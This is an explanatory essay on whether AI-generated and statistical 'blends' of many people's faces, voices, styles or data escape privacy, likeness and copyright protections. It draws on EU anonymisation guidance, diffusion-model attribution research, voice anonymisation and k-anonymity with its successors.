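# Blending many sources: do outputs made from many people escape protections for privacy, likeness and style?

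## What blending is and which protections it is said to escape

Blending means making one output from the material of many people, none of whom supplied most of it. The output, called a blend, may be a table of statistics, a face, a voice, a text or a picture. Its sources are the people whose data, likeness or work went into it. Statisticians have long published blends such as averages, and AI systems now also make them from photographs, recordings and prose. Many of the rules that protect privacy, likeness and creative work apply only when somebody can connect an output to a particular person, so people who make or publish blends can argue that those rules do not cover blends.

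Suppose a phone company uses software to create a presenter, Mira, for its advertisements instead of hiring an actor. Mira's face comes from photographs of several thousand people. Her voice comes from recordings of several thousand more, and her manner of speaking (the pauses, the half-finished jokes) comes from the scripts and interviews of thousands of others. The company didn't ask or pay any of them.

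Companies already make characters of this kind. Vodafone's German arm has tried an AI-generated presenter on TikTok (Fortune, 2025). Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" from the studio Particle6, drew interest from talent agents and anger from actors (Smith, 2025, *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*). By July 2026 the studio was planning a feature film with the character in the lead (Pierrepont, 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*).

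### Ways to make a blend

The oldest way to blend sources is to average them. For Mira's face, the company could line up 4,000 photographs so that the eyes and mouths coincide, then average the colour at each point. Anyone with the list of photographs would know that each one contributed exactly one four-thousandth of the result.

Voices need something else, because a hundred recordings played together sound like a crowd. Engineers average embeddings instead. A model, in the AI sense, is a program whose internal settings a computer has adjusted to fit a body of examples, the training data. An embedding is the list of numbers by which such a model represents a face, voice, picture or text, so that similar items have similar numbers. Average the lists of a hundred speakers, pass the result to a speech synthesiser, and a single voice comes out. The system in *EASY* (2025) computes

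$$s_{\text{anon}} = \alpha \bar{s} + (1 - \alpha)\hat{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of embeddings picked at random from a pool of speakers, $\hat{s}$ is an artificial embedding drawn from a bell curve, and $\alpha$ sets the proportions.

A company can also train a generative model, which produces new items resembling its training data. Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the computer adds random noise to pictures and adjusts the model until it predicts that noise well. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Every training photograph slightly changes the same settings in the model. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, trained diffusion models on 162,770 photographs of 8,192 celebrities. A company that made Mira this way could say whose pictures it had collected, but not how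 much of Mira came from each.

Finally, a user can ask a model to combine sources by name, such as one presenter's smile with another's delivery. Such a blend has few sources, and the prompt (the written instruction to the model) names them. In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) built an image generator for requests that draw on several sources at once. It has a shared base model and a separate add-on for each source, and a fixed rule sets the weight of each add-on based on the prompt. The nine sources were four virtual artists and five invented characters, so the experiment used no artist's work without consent. When prompts named a character and described a scene suited to one of the artists, the best version produced both the character and a suitable style in 64% of images.

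### The protections and the argument

Three kinds of protection are relevant to Mira. Data privacy law covers information about identifiable people, so it does not cover a record that describes nobody in particular. Likeness law includes the right of publicity, which in many US states lets people control commercial use of their name, face, voice or other marks of identity. A claimant has to show that the face in the advertisement is theirs. Authors' rights protect particular works, not style, so a writer who recognizes their own style in Mira's lines has to point to a work whose protected expression the lines copy.

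Each of these contains an identifiability test, which means it protects a person only if somebody can tie the output to that person in particular. New York's new disclosure law for "synthetic performers" in advertisements covers figures that nobody would recognise as an identifiable performer. On the reading in Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026), right-of-publicity statutes therefore do not cover these figures.

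The blending argument runs as follows:

1. The protection applies only if somebody can tie the output to one person.
2. Nobody can tie a blend to one person.
3. So the protection does not apply to a blend.

Some people take a further step:

4. So the blend wrongs nobody.

Engineers tend to state premise 2 as plain description. *EASY* describes the averaged voice as one that "does not correspond to any real speaker". An average usually differs from every value that went into it, but an averaged voice may still be close to one of the source voices, or to the voice of someone outside the pool. Dai and Gifford (2026) give the most developed version of the whole argument in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They found that a model with enough training data often produces the same picture whichever single source is left out. They wrote that this "ostensibly provides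 a refutation of access". Access to the original is one of the things a copyright claimant in the United States has to establish. They also concluded that generated people are often causally independent of the people in the training data, which "effectively" preserves the real people's privacy.

Gifford partly argued for step 4 in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). He presented untraceable outputs as a goal for AI companies, so that they can show they are not making derivatives of individual people or items. Paul Melcher, who writes about the photography business for the trade site Kaptur, objected that this gives a legal defence to companies that scrape enough pictures but not to those that scrape only a few.

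Actors reject step 4. Smith reported that their union, SAG-AFTRA, said Particle6's character came from a program trained on "countless professional performers" without permission or payment, and that the former child actor Mara Wilson asked about the "hundreds of living young women" whose faces went into it. Wilson gave no basis for the number or for the claim that anyone composited faces, and Particle6 disputes that it used any performer's likeness without consent. But the complaint would be the same if the number were ten thousand, because it concerns unpaid use and lost work, neither of which requires a recognisable face. Pierrepont reported that Sean Astin, the union's president, has said credit and pay should follow the work that goes into such characters. Step 4 follows from step 3 only if nobody has a grievance beyond what the existing rules recognise, and hardly anyone would defend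 that claim about rules in general.

Steps 1 to 3 are stronger, since they form a valid argument as long as "tie to one person" means the same thing in both premises.

### What "identifiable" can mean

It often doesn't. "Identifiable" covers at least four separate questions:

- Recognition: can someone recognise a person in the output?
- Singling out: can someone distinguish one person's record from all the others, with or without a name?
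- Membership: can someone tell whether a given person's data went into the blend?
- Influence: would the output differ if that person had been left out?

A simplified version of Mira's voice shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose the company averages the pitch of six speakers: 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 240 hertz. This gives Mira a pitch of 140 hertz. Eva is the speaker at 140 hertz, and Dana is the one at 240. Frank also speaks at 140 hertz, but the company never recorded him. Suppose also that listeners recognise voices by pitch alone, and that an investigator knows everyone's pitch but not whom the company recorded.

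| | Recognisable? | Record singled out? | Use detectable? | Output without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (240 Hz) | No | Only with extra facts | Yes | 120 Hz |
| Eva (140 Hz) | Yes | Only with extra facts | No | 140 Hz |
| Frank (140 Hz, never recorded) | Yes | No | No | 140 Hz |

Dana changed the voice more than anyone else, but no listener would recognize her in it. An investigator who is sure who the other five speakers are can still detect that she took part, because those five alone would average 120. Eva's friends hear her in every advertisement, yet the voice would be identical without her, so the investigator cannot tell whether she was included.

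The extra facts in the singling-out column might include the number of speakers. If the company reveals that there were six, someone who knows all the pitches except the one Eva contributed can multiply the average by six, subtract the known pitches, and find the remaining record, at 140 hertz. This singles out a record but doesn't establish whether it is Eva's or Frank's.

The performer Briony Monroe may be in roughly Frank's position. She told STV News, in *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress*, that one picture of Tilly Norwood bears "a striking resemblance to myself". Particle6 answered that the likeness is a coincidence and that it had not used her image, voice or data in any way. Both could be right. A program that produces enough plausible faces will eventually produce one that resembles a real person, and nobody can tell from the picture alone whether the resemblance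 is a coincidence or the program used that person's image.

Resemblance is not always a coincidence, though. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, studied an older type of generative model and identified generated faces that shared the identity of someone in the training data without copying any training photograph. Even in a varied collection, a person with too many pictures was at risk. Anyone who recognises that person in a generated face also learns that their pictures were in the training data.

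### What leaving one person out can show

Influence is the hardest of the four to measure, because the direct way to find out what a model would have produced without someone is to retrain it without them, once for every person. In 2024, Dai and Gifford avoided this by training about 22 smaller models, each on roughly half the data, and averaging their predictions. Each source has its own combination of models trained on it, and every combination contains the same number of models. Switching off the models trained on one person therefore always leaves at least one model trained on each other person. Twenty-two models allow 705,432 such combinations, more than enough to give each of 8,192 celebrities a different one.

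For the 2026 study, Dai and Gifford built 24 of these sets, on collections of 256 to 162,770 images, and measured the largest change that any single removal could cause in a given output. That change shrank steadily as the collections grew, even when they removed all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. With 1,336 artworks in the training data, the nearest match to one generated image was *Man in Prayer*, attributed to either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the image a good deal. With 50,000 artworks, the nearest match to another generated image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of his work changed almost nothing.

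This is strong evidence that a source's influence on an output and the output's resemblance to that source diverge at scale. Removing one source switches off about half the models, so one might have expected larger changes. The comparison with ordinary retraining rests on less evidence. It covers 1,282 models, each trained on at most 1,024 images of handwritten digits, and a repeat with small pictures of clothing. The largest collection is also thousands of times smaller than those behind some commercial generators, which still produce near-copies of training pictures at a rate of around one in a million.

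The legal conclusions are weaker than the measurements because they use findings about influence to answer other questions. In US copyright law, access ordinarily means that the maker had a reasonable opportunity to see the work. A company that trained on a picture had that opportunity, whether or not a particular output depended on the picture. The experiment measured influence, but access looks much more like membership, meaning whether the picture was in the training data. In MIT's account, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, drew the more modest lesson that courts will need ways other than attribution to assess copying. On privacy, even if a person's data had little influence on one output, someone might still be able to detect that person's membership from the model itself or from many of its outputs.

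Asking whether the output would differ without a source can also refer either to this particular picture or to the chances of getting pictures like it, and a source could matter for one and not the other. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that removing a source may change the picture produced from the same random noise, while leaving the original picture just as likely to appear from some other noise.

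A source may also have low influence only because someone else supplied the same thing. Murata and colleagues added near-duplicates of two of their invented characters. Removing either the original or its near-duplicate left the character in the regenerated images, but removing both made it disappear. Kaptur's Melcher makes the same point about famous pictures: a work survives the deletion of one file because a large collection also contains reproductions, crops and descriptions of it. Similarly, removing any one of Mira's thousands of sources may not change the face, even though the face could not exist without them.

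Low influence also doesn't hold for every way of blending. When Murata and colleagues removed a character that the prompt named (one without a twin), it disappeared entirely from the output. Their sources sit in separate add-ons, which makes removal unusually clean, but premise 2 is clearly weakest where a user has chosen a few sources by name.

### The person hidden and the people used

The company uses everyone in Mira as material and has no particular interest in concealing them. Other blends are meant to hide someone. When a hospital publishes average blood pressures, the patients it wants to hide are also the people whose data it averages, so one guarantee can cover both roles.

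Voice anonymisation hides a speaker's voice by blending the voices of other people. Suppose the company hires an actress to speak Mira's lines, and the actress doesn't want the public to recognise her voice. Software keeps her words and replaces her voice with one built from strangers' voices. One entry in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a competition for systems that conceal who is speaking, finds the 200 voices in a pool that are least like the speaker's and averages 100 of them, picked at random. The system in *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) uses only ten reference speakers, taking from each the recording least like the original voice. The method works for the actress if listeners don't recognise her, but they might still recognise one of the ten reference speakers, and a test that only measures whether the actress is recognisable would not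 detect this.

Some systems use one real person's voice at this step instead of a blend. The system in *Voice Conversion-based Privacy through Adversarial Information Hiding* (2024) gives each utterance the voice of a single speaker, chosen at random from a public collection of recordings. The better it works, the more convincingly that speaker appears to say things they never said.

Its designers had it pick voices at random to help hide the speaker. If a system always picks the voices least like the speaker's, the replacement tends to have the opposite traits, and an observer who knows the rule can infer what the speaker sounds like. Averaging 100 voices probably makes this harder, but a deep replacement voice would still suggest that the actress has a high one.

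## When the law treats a person as identifiable

Premise 1 of the blending argument is roughly true under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data privacy law. The GDPR covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (a human being, as opposed to a company), but not anonymous information. If Mira's face and voice are anonymous, the phone company can publish, copy and sell them without regard to the GDPR. But the law treats many people as identifiable even though nobody could recognise or name them, so a blend can fail to be anonymous in more ways than premise 2 suggests.

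The definition has two parts: the information must relate to a person, and somebody must be able to identify that person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, explained both in its July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Information can relate to someone through its content, as a medical record does, or through its purpose, as the value of a house does when an official uses it to set the owner's tax. It can also relate to someone through its effect, as when location data collected to plan taxi routes also reveals when a driver takes a break. To decide whether the person is identifiable, an assessor considers all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the technology and the other information within reach. The data is anonymous if the chance of identifying the person is insignificant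 in practice, even if it isn't zero.

### Whose means count

Often one organisation has the data and another has the information needed to identify people. Patrick Breyer sued the German government for storing the IP addresses of people who visited federal websites. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that a visitor's internet provider kept assigning new ones. Only the provider, not the website operator, could work out who had used an address. In *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the address was personal data for the operator if the operator had a legal way to identify the visitor with the provider's information. The Court was interpreting an older law that counted means of identification likely to be used "either by the controller or by any other person", the controller being whoever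 decides why and how to process the data. The Court's test was narrower than a literal reading of that phrase, which would make an address personal data for everyone as soon as one company anywhere could name the visitor.

The Court went further in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by one bank's rescue, replaced their names with codes (pseudonymisation), and sent the comments to a consultancy. The Court accepted that such data can be personal for the agency, which can match codes to names, and anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic way to do so. The agency still had to inform people of who would receive their comments. As the EDPB explains, that duty arose when the agency collected the comments, so only the agency's ability to identify people mattered.

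This relative test helps the phone company less than one might expect, because Mira appears in public. In *OC v Commission*, the Court assessed a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists because officials had written it to distribute to journalists. For a published advertisement, the relevant viewers include the sources' friends, journalists and any firm with face recognition software. The relative test matters more when the company gives a partner a dataset or a model in confidence. Even then, if the partner is a contractor working on the company's instructions, the Board would judge the contractor's data by whom the company, rather than the contractor, can identify.

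### Distinguishing someone without a name

For the EDPB, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A name is only one way to do this. In the draft's example, a camera films a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so that combination singles them out. An advertising firm that tells browsers apart by their settings also identifies their users, even if it never learns who they are, because it can choose which advertisements each one sees. In terms of the four questions asked about Mira's voice, singling someone out is enough if it allows different treatment, even if nobody recognises them.

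The Board is also wary of several reasons an organisation might give for thinking nobody will identify anyone. It cautions against relying on a lack of motive, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical safeguards, but the parties can revise or ignore it. A legal ban usually counts, unless there is good evidence that somebody will break it. In one of the draft's examples, a media company plans to share data with a law-abiding public authority, and nobody could trace the data to individuals without the company's own files. But the company's network security is out of date and intruders have got in before, so the shared data would not be anonymous for intruders.

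Averages and totals are not exempt. Under paragraph 17 of the draft, aggregate data may relate to an individual if some technique could extract information about that individual from it. For example, someone could subtract one salary total from another and learn what a single engineer earns. Sometimes no extraction is necessary. A manager who learns that the whole team answered a survey, and that nobody scored the company culture above 3 out of 5, knows that each member is critical of it.

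### Three criteria for anonymous data

The EDPB turns the definition into three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of attributes relating to a single individual. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes the Board's illustration, five patient records with sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis. All five combinations are unique.
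- **No Linkage:** nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. This is the wording of the law firm William Fry, in *The EDPB's anonymisation standard new draft guidelines*.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific, meaning that it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful, meaning roughly that it depends on that person's data and could affect their rights and interests.

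Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. An organisation can apply the tests in a simplified way, which ignores differences in what holders know, or in a contextual way, which looks at each holder separately. The simplified approach may treat some anonymous data as personal. The contextual approach follows the legal test more closely, but the organisation may overlook something another holder knows.

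Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis and may still be anonymous. According to *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, the remaining question for a unique record is whether its uniqueness lets the holder distinguish the person and treat them differently, by means reasonably likely to be used. When someone can link records, the Board would have the organisation test the combined data again. Matching two records on sex, year of birth and a shortened postcode doesn't identify anyone if several people share that combination, but it does if the second record also contains a name.

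A technique counts only if it is accurate enough for somebody to act on the result. In one of the draft's examples, an attempt to infer salaries in a large organisation succeeds with confidence for one employee, but it does not count because nobody can tell which employee it is. If somebody could tell, that one success would be enough, because the Board would treat a dataset as anonymous only if everyone in it is protected. So if someone could recover one of the 4,000 faces behind Mira's from a file the company shares, the whole file would contain personal data, unless the company handled the exposed part separately.

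These criteria are still a proposal. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### With and without one person's records

Whether a person is identifiable from a blend depends mostly on the word "meaningful". Almost any fact about people in general supports a guess about a particular person. If every such guess made the underlying fact personal data, no statistic could be anonymous, so the EDPB asks whether the guess relies on that person's own records.

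Ideally, an organisation would trace how someone reaches the conclusion. If the software is too opaque for that, paragraph 71 of the draft suggests making the output twice, once with the person's records and once without. A footnote gives the reasoning in symbols. Let $D$ be the original data, including records about a man named John Smith, and let $A$ be the anonymisation process, so that $A(D)$ is the output. Let $D'$ be the same data with everything about Smith removed, and let $S$ be something that an observer wants to know about him. The observer may also have other information, $I$. The inference does not rely on Smith's records if it works in the same way from both outputs, which one could write as

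$$P(S \mid A(D), I) \approx P(S \mid A(D'), I)$$

Suppose a hospital releases a statistical model, and an insurer that knows Smith's age and city uses it to put his chance of having diabetes at 30%. If a model made without his records also gives 30%, the insurer has learned about people like Smith. If the two figures are 95% and 30%, the model is passing on something from his file, and it relates to him. (Differential privacy is a way of putting a mathematical limit on a comparison of this kind.)

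The draft's simplest example is the statement "Green is a popular colour", from which someone could infer that a man named Connor likes green. "Connor likes green" is personal data about Connor, but the general statement isn't, because it supports the same guess whether or not anyone asked him. The Board applies the same reasoning to a bank whose old loan records show that people with certain attributes tend to default. The bank concludes that a new applicant, who was never in those records, is a bad risk. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't make the old records personal data. This test therefore doesn't cover harm to a group of similar people.

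In the pitch example, Mira's average is 140 hertz with or without Eva, so if the company publishes only the average, nothing inferred from it can rely on Eva's recording. If the company also publishes the number of speakers, the output is 140 hertz from six people with Eva and 140 hertz from five without her. Only the first lets an investigator who knows the other pitches work out hers. The comparison therefore has to cover everything the company publishes. The company never recorded Frank, so it has no records of him to remove. His friends may think they hear him in the advertisement, but the average still does not depend on data about him.

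This test resembles the one Dai and Gifford ran when they removed one person or artist at a time from an image generator's training data. Their results are therefore somewhat relevant to European law, more so than to the question of access in US copyright law. If a generated face is the same with or without one person's photographs, it is hard to argue that an inference from that face relies on those photographs. But the photographs' low influence on one picture is weak evidence about the whole model.

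The footnote's last step, from "the inference works without Smith's records" to "the inference comes from the population at large", also has a gap. If the data includes the DNA of Smith's brother, removing Smith's own DNA might barely change what a geneticist can infer about him, but the inference would come from one close relative. The draft defines the population at large as a large group described by extrapolation from a sample, which doesn't fit a single brother. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, raises a related difficulty about identification, which is that keeping a dataset away from relatives doesn't stop someone else from using the relatives' genetic information to identify a person in it. Murata and colleagues' near-duplicate characters pose the same problem for images, because when either one was removed, the other remained. So a difference between the two outputs is good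 evidence that the inference relies on someone's records, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

The comparison also requires the original data. If an organisation has deleted that data, the Board would let it argue that anyone could have reached the same conclusion from general knowledge. This argument is easy to make for a favourite colour but would be much harder to make for a model trained on a large and varied collection of photographs.

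### Synthetic data, AI models and the making of a blend

Synthetic data consists of artificial records generated by a model fitted to real ones. The EDPB discusses it together with AI models because both represent correlations in the original information instead of the information itself. Neither is automatically anonymous. Someone can query the artificial records, or prompt the model, with facts they already know about a person and learn new ones. If the new facts are specific and meaningful, the data fails the No Inference criterion. Detecting that a person's record was in the original data may be enough on its own to fail it. For example, if all the records behind a supposedly anonymous dataset came from a rowing club, and the dataset's attributes reveal that Alex's record was among them, they also reveal that Alex belongs to the club.

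The Board had already addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, of December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about individuals from the model itself or obtain such data through ordinary queries, deliberately or not, taking into account all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Opinion gives examples of models that fail this test by design, including a generative model adjusted on one person's recordings to imitate that person's voice. A model trained on thousands of speakers to produce a new voice is a better candidate for anonymity, but the company would still have to produce evidence that nobody can recover the speakers' data.

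The law still regulates the earlier steps even when the output is fully anonymous. The photographs are personal data when the company collects them, and anonymising personal data itself needs a legal basis, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* also points out. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, applies the GDPR to companies that collect personal data from websites for training. Most private companies rely on a "legitimate interest". They must show that they have one, that they need the personal data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. They should also consider whether synthetic data would do instead.

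Step 3 of the blending argument can therefore be true of Mira but false of the work that produced her. A person whose photograph the company collected unlawfully can complain about the collection. But under Opinion 28/2024, if a developer trains a model unlawfully and the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This is a substantial concession to the blending argument, since a company could break the law at the start and still end up with a product outside the GDPR. Authorities could penalise the collection, but the sources couldn't use the GDPR to object to Mira herself.

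### De-identified data in the United States

US law draws a similar line with more specific rules. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, and the main federal example supports this. Under HIPAA, the law on health records, a hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, full-face photographs and voiceprints, as long as it doesn't know of a way to identify someone from what is left. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. The first route is much easier to follow than the European test, but it is also easier to satisfy while leaving an unusual patient identifiable.

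California's consumer privacy law exempts both "deidentified" and "aggregate" information. Aggregate information describes a group, with individual identities removed, and must not be reasonably linkable to any consumer or household. An average that fails this test is not exempt as aggregate information. To use the exemption for de-identified information, a business must publicly promise not to re-identify anyone and bind recipients by contract to the same rules, whereas the European Board treats contracts as a supplement to technical protection. Since 2025 the law has also provided that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, which makes its treatment of models similar to that in Opinion 28/2024.

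### The dispute over the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft showing the governments' changes to the proposal, quotes the Commission's explanation of the test but marks it for replacement. Under the Commission's version, information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person. If the organisation passed it to someone who had such means, it would become personal data only for the recipient. The Commission would also have gained the power to set technical criteria for pseudonymised data.

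The case for a relative test is strongest when the organisation holding the data cannot identify anyone in it. Suppose a hospital sends patient records without names to an independent research institute that has no way to find the patients. If the GDPR applied to the institute in full, the institute would owe duties to people it can't locate, and the hospital would have less reason to remove the names. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, from the same series of commentaries as *Anonymisation After SRB*, argues that a contextual test doesn't lower protection in principle, because the result still depends on who can realistically identify someone. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports looking at an organisation's actual capabilities, as a corrective to regulators who count purely hypothetical ones. It objects that the Council moved this approach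 from the binding text to an explanatory recital.

But data gets passed on, and the means of identifying people improve. The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of re-identification, so an assessment that is correct today may be wrong in a few years. The organisation also judges for itself whether it can identify people, and the people in the data usually can't check. In February 2026, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition in Joint Opinion 2/2026. The IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to letting the Commission decide what stops being personal data after pseudonymisation, because that would let it change the scope of the law. White's *EU member states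 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, as saying that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

Both sides accept the Court's ruling that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. They disagree more about what happens when data changes hands. For example, a broker might sell a list of speakers' embeddings, without names, to a bank that holds voiceprints of its customers. Under the Commission's wording, the list becomes personal data only for the bank. On the Board's reading of *EDPS v SRB*, it also becomes personal data for the broker if the broker is reasonably likely to sell it to someone who may be able to identify the speakers. The Board's position seems better here, because otherwise a company could profit from selling identifiable voices while owing the speakers nothing,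 as long as it avoided learning their names.

The governments took much the same view. An early Council draft dropped the new definition, and EDRi, a digital rights network, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Under the Council's June text, transferring data to someone able to identify people made it personal for both sender and recipient. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reported that the governments' September text would not treat pseudonymised data as personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, but left the general definition unchanged. On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position. It keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise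 simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

Another clause in the Council's position may matter more to Mira's sources, because it covers how their data is collected and used. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the clause would let companies with a legitimate interest train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, and that people would keep a right to object. The privacy group noyb reads the clause as making such use lawful almost automatically. Its founder, Max Schrems, called this "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). If noyb is right, the people whose photographs went into Mira would lose much of their claim at the collection stage, whether or not anyone could identify them in the result. None of this is law yet. Parliament had no position as of 25 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees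 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Rudl expects one in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin.

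## Hiding a person in a group of similar records

Medical researchers often need to see which kinds of patient had which illnesses, so a hospital can't give them only averages. It can instead make each record vaguer until several patients fit the same description. Nobody can then tell which of those patients a record belongs to, so premise 2 of the blending argument seems to hold.

### Records without names

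In the 1990s, organizations that published data about people commonly removed names, addresses and phone numbers and assumed that the rest was anonymous. The Massachusetts commission that buys health insurance for state employees removed these details from its records on about 135,000 employees and their families, then gave one copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. Both files contained each person's ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and date of birth.

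In *k-anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) used William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, as an example. Six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. Anyone with both the voter list and the medical data could therefore attach his name to his diagnoses and medication. Linking nameless data back to a person is called re-identification. ZIP code, sex and birth date are quasi-identifiers, meaning attributes that identify someone when combined with others. From 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that these three were probably enough to make 87% of the US population unique.

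The Weld match was less certain than it looks because a voter list leaves out people who haven't registered. An unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code would have been a second candidate, but he wouldn't have appeared on the list. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, wrote that the match was only "purportedly achieved" with the voter list. The 87% estimate doesn't have this problem because it comes from a census.

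Netflix faced a harder case when it published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, compared the ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. They found the Netflix records of known users, which exposed those users' apparent political preferences. Their method worked even when some of the attacker's information was wrong or someone had altered the data slightly. Netflix couldn't list a handful of attributes that outsiders might know, as a hospital can, because any film might be one that a subscriber had also reviewed in public.

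### Groups of at least k

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, developed with Pierangela Samarati. The publisher first chooses a set $Q$ of quasi-identifiers. For each record $r$ in the published table $T$, it counts the records with the same values, including $r$ itself:

$$n_Q(r) = \left|\{\, s \in T : s[Q] = r[Q] \,\}\right|$$

The table is k-anonymous with respect to $Q$ if $n_Q(r) \ge k$ for every record. To get there, the publisher replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age of 34 with "30–39", or removes values and whole records. (Engineers later did something similar with photographs, by averaging k faces.)

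Suppose a hospital publishes the last three columns of this table and keeps the first two to itself:

| Real postcode | Real age | Published postcode | Published age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60611 | 31 | 6061* | 30–39 | Hepatitis |
| 60614 | 34 | 6061* | 30–39 | Hepatitis |
| 60618 | 38 | 6061* | 30–39 | Hepatitis |
| 60622 | 52 | 6062* | 50–59 | Asthma |
| 60625 | 55 | 6062* | 50–59 | Diabetes |
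| 60629 | 57 | 6062* | 50–59 | Asthma |

The published table is 3-anonymous, with postcode and age as the quasi-identifiers. Owen is 34 and lives in 60614, and his neighbour knows he was in this hospital. She finds three records that could be his and can't tell which one is, but all three patients have hepatitis, so she learns that Owen has it. The EDPB's No Inference criterion is meant to catch this kind of disclosure.

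Groups like Owen's can arise by chance. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues considered a table of 60,000 people split into groups of five, where each person has one of three diagnoses. If the diagnoses are equally common and unrelated to age or address, the chance that all five members of a group share one is $3 \times (1/3)^5$, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then have a single diagnosis, exposing the diagnoses of some 740 people. Real illnesses cluster by age and place, so a real table could easily have more such groups.

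Even a mixed group may reveal a person's condition to a reader who knows something else about them. The 55-year-old in the table is in a group whose members have either asthma or diabetes. A colleague who has seen him eat cake every day, and is sure he isn't diabetic, would conclude that he has asthma. That conclusion is wrong, but nothing in the table would lead the colleague to doubt it.

### Two repairs

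Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least $l$ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, here the diagnosis. A reader then has to rule out $l - 1$ diagnoses to be sure of the last one. The publisher can set $l$ without knowing what any particular reader knows. One version measures how evenly the values are spread. If $p_s$ is the share of the group with diagnosis $s$, the group passes when

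$$-\sum_s p_s \log p_s \ge \log l$$

Owen's group scores zero on the left-hand side, so it is only 1-diverse. The other group has two diagnoses in the proportions 2 to 1, which makes it about 1.9-diverse, so it narrowly fails a requirement of $l = 2$. The hospital could pass by merging all six patients into one group, which would have three diagnoses and be about 2.75-diverse. But it would then have to publish every postcode as 606** and every age as 30–59, and researchers would learn almost nothing about who gets which illness.

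A group can also be diverse and still reveal a lot about its members. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 people in a table have a certain virus, and half the members of one group have it. That group is 2-diverse by the formula, the best score possible with two outcomes. Yet anyone who finds a friend in it will raise their estimate of the friend's chance of infection from 1% to 50%. Or suppose the diagnoses in a group are gastritis, stomach ulcers and stomach cancer. Anyone who finds a friend in that group will learn that the friend has a stomach disease, even without knowing which one.

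*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) addressed both problems by comparing each group with the whole table. A group satisfies t-closeness if its distribution of the sensitive attribute is within a distance $t$ of the table's distribution. The usual measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far. Related illnesses can count as close together, so a group with only stomach complaints would still be far from a table with every kind of illness. In the virus example the distance is 0.49, so the group fails for any smaller $t$.

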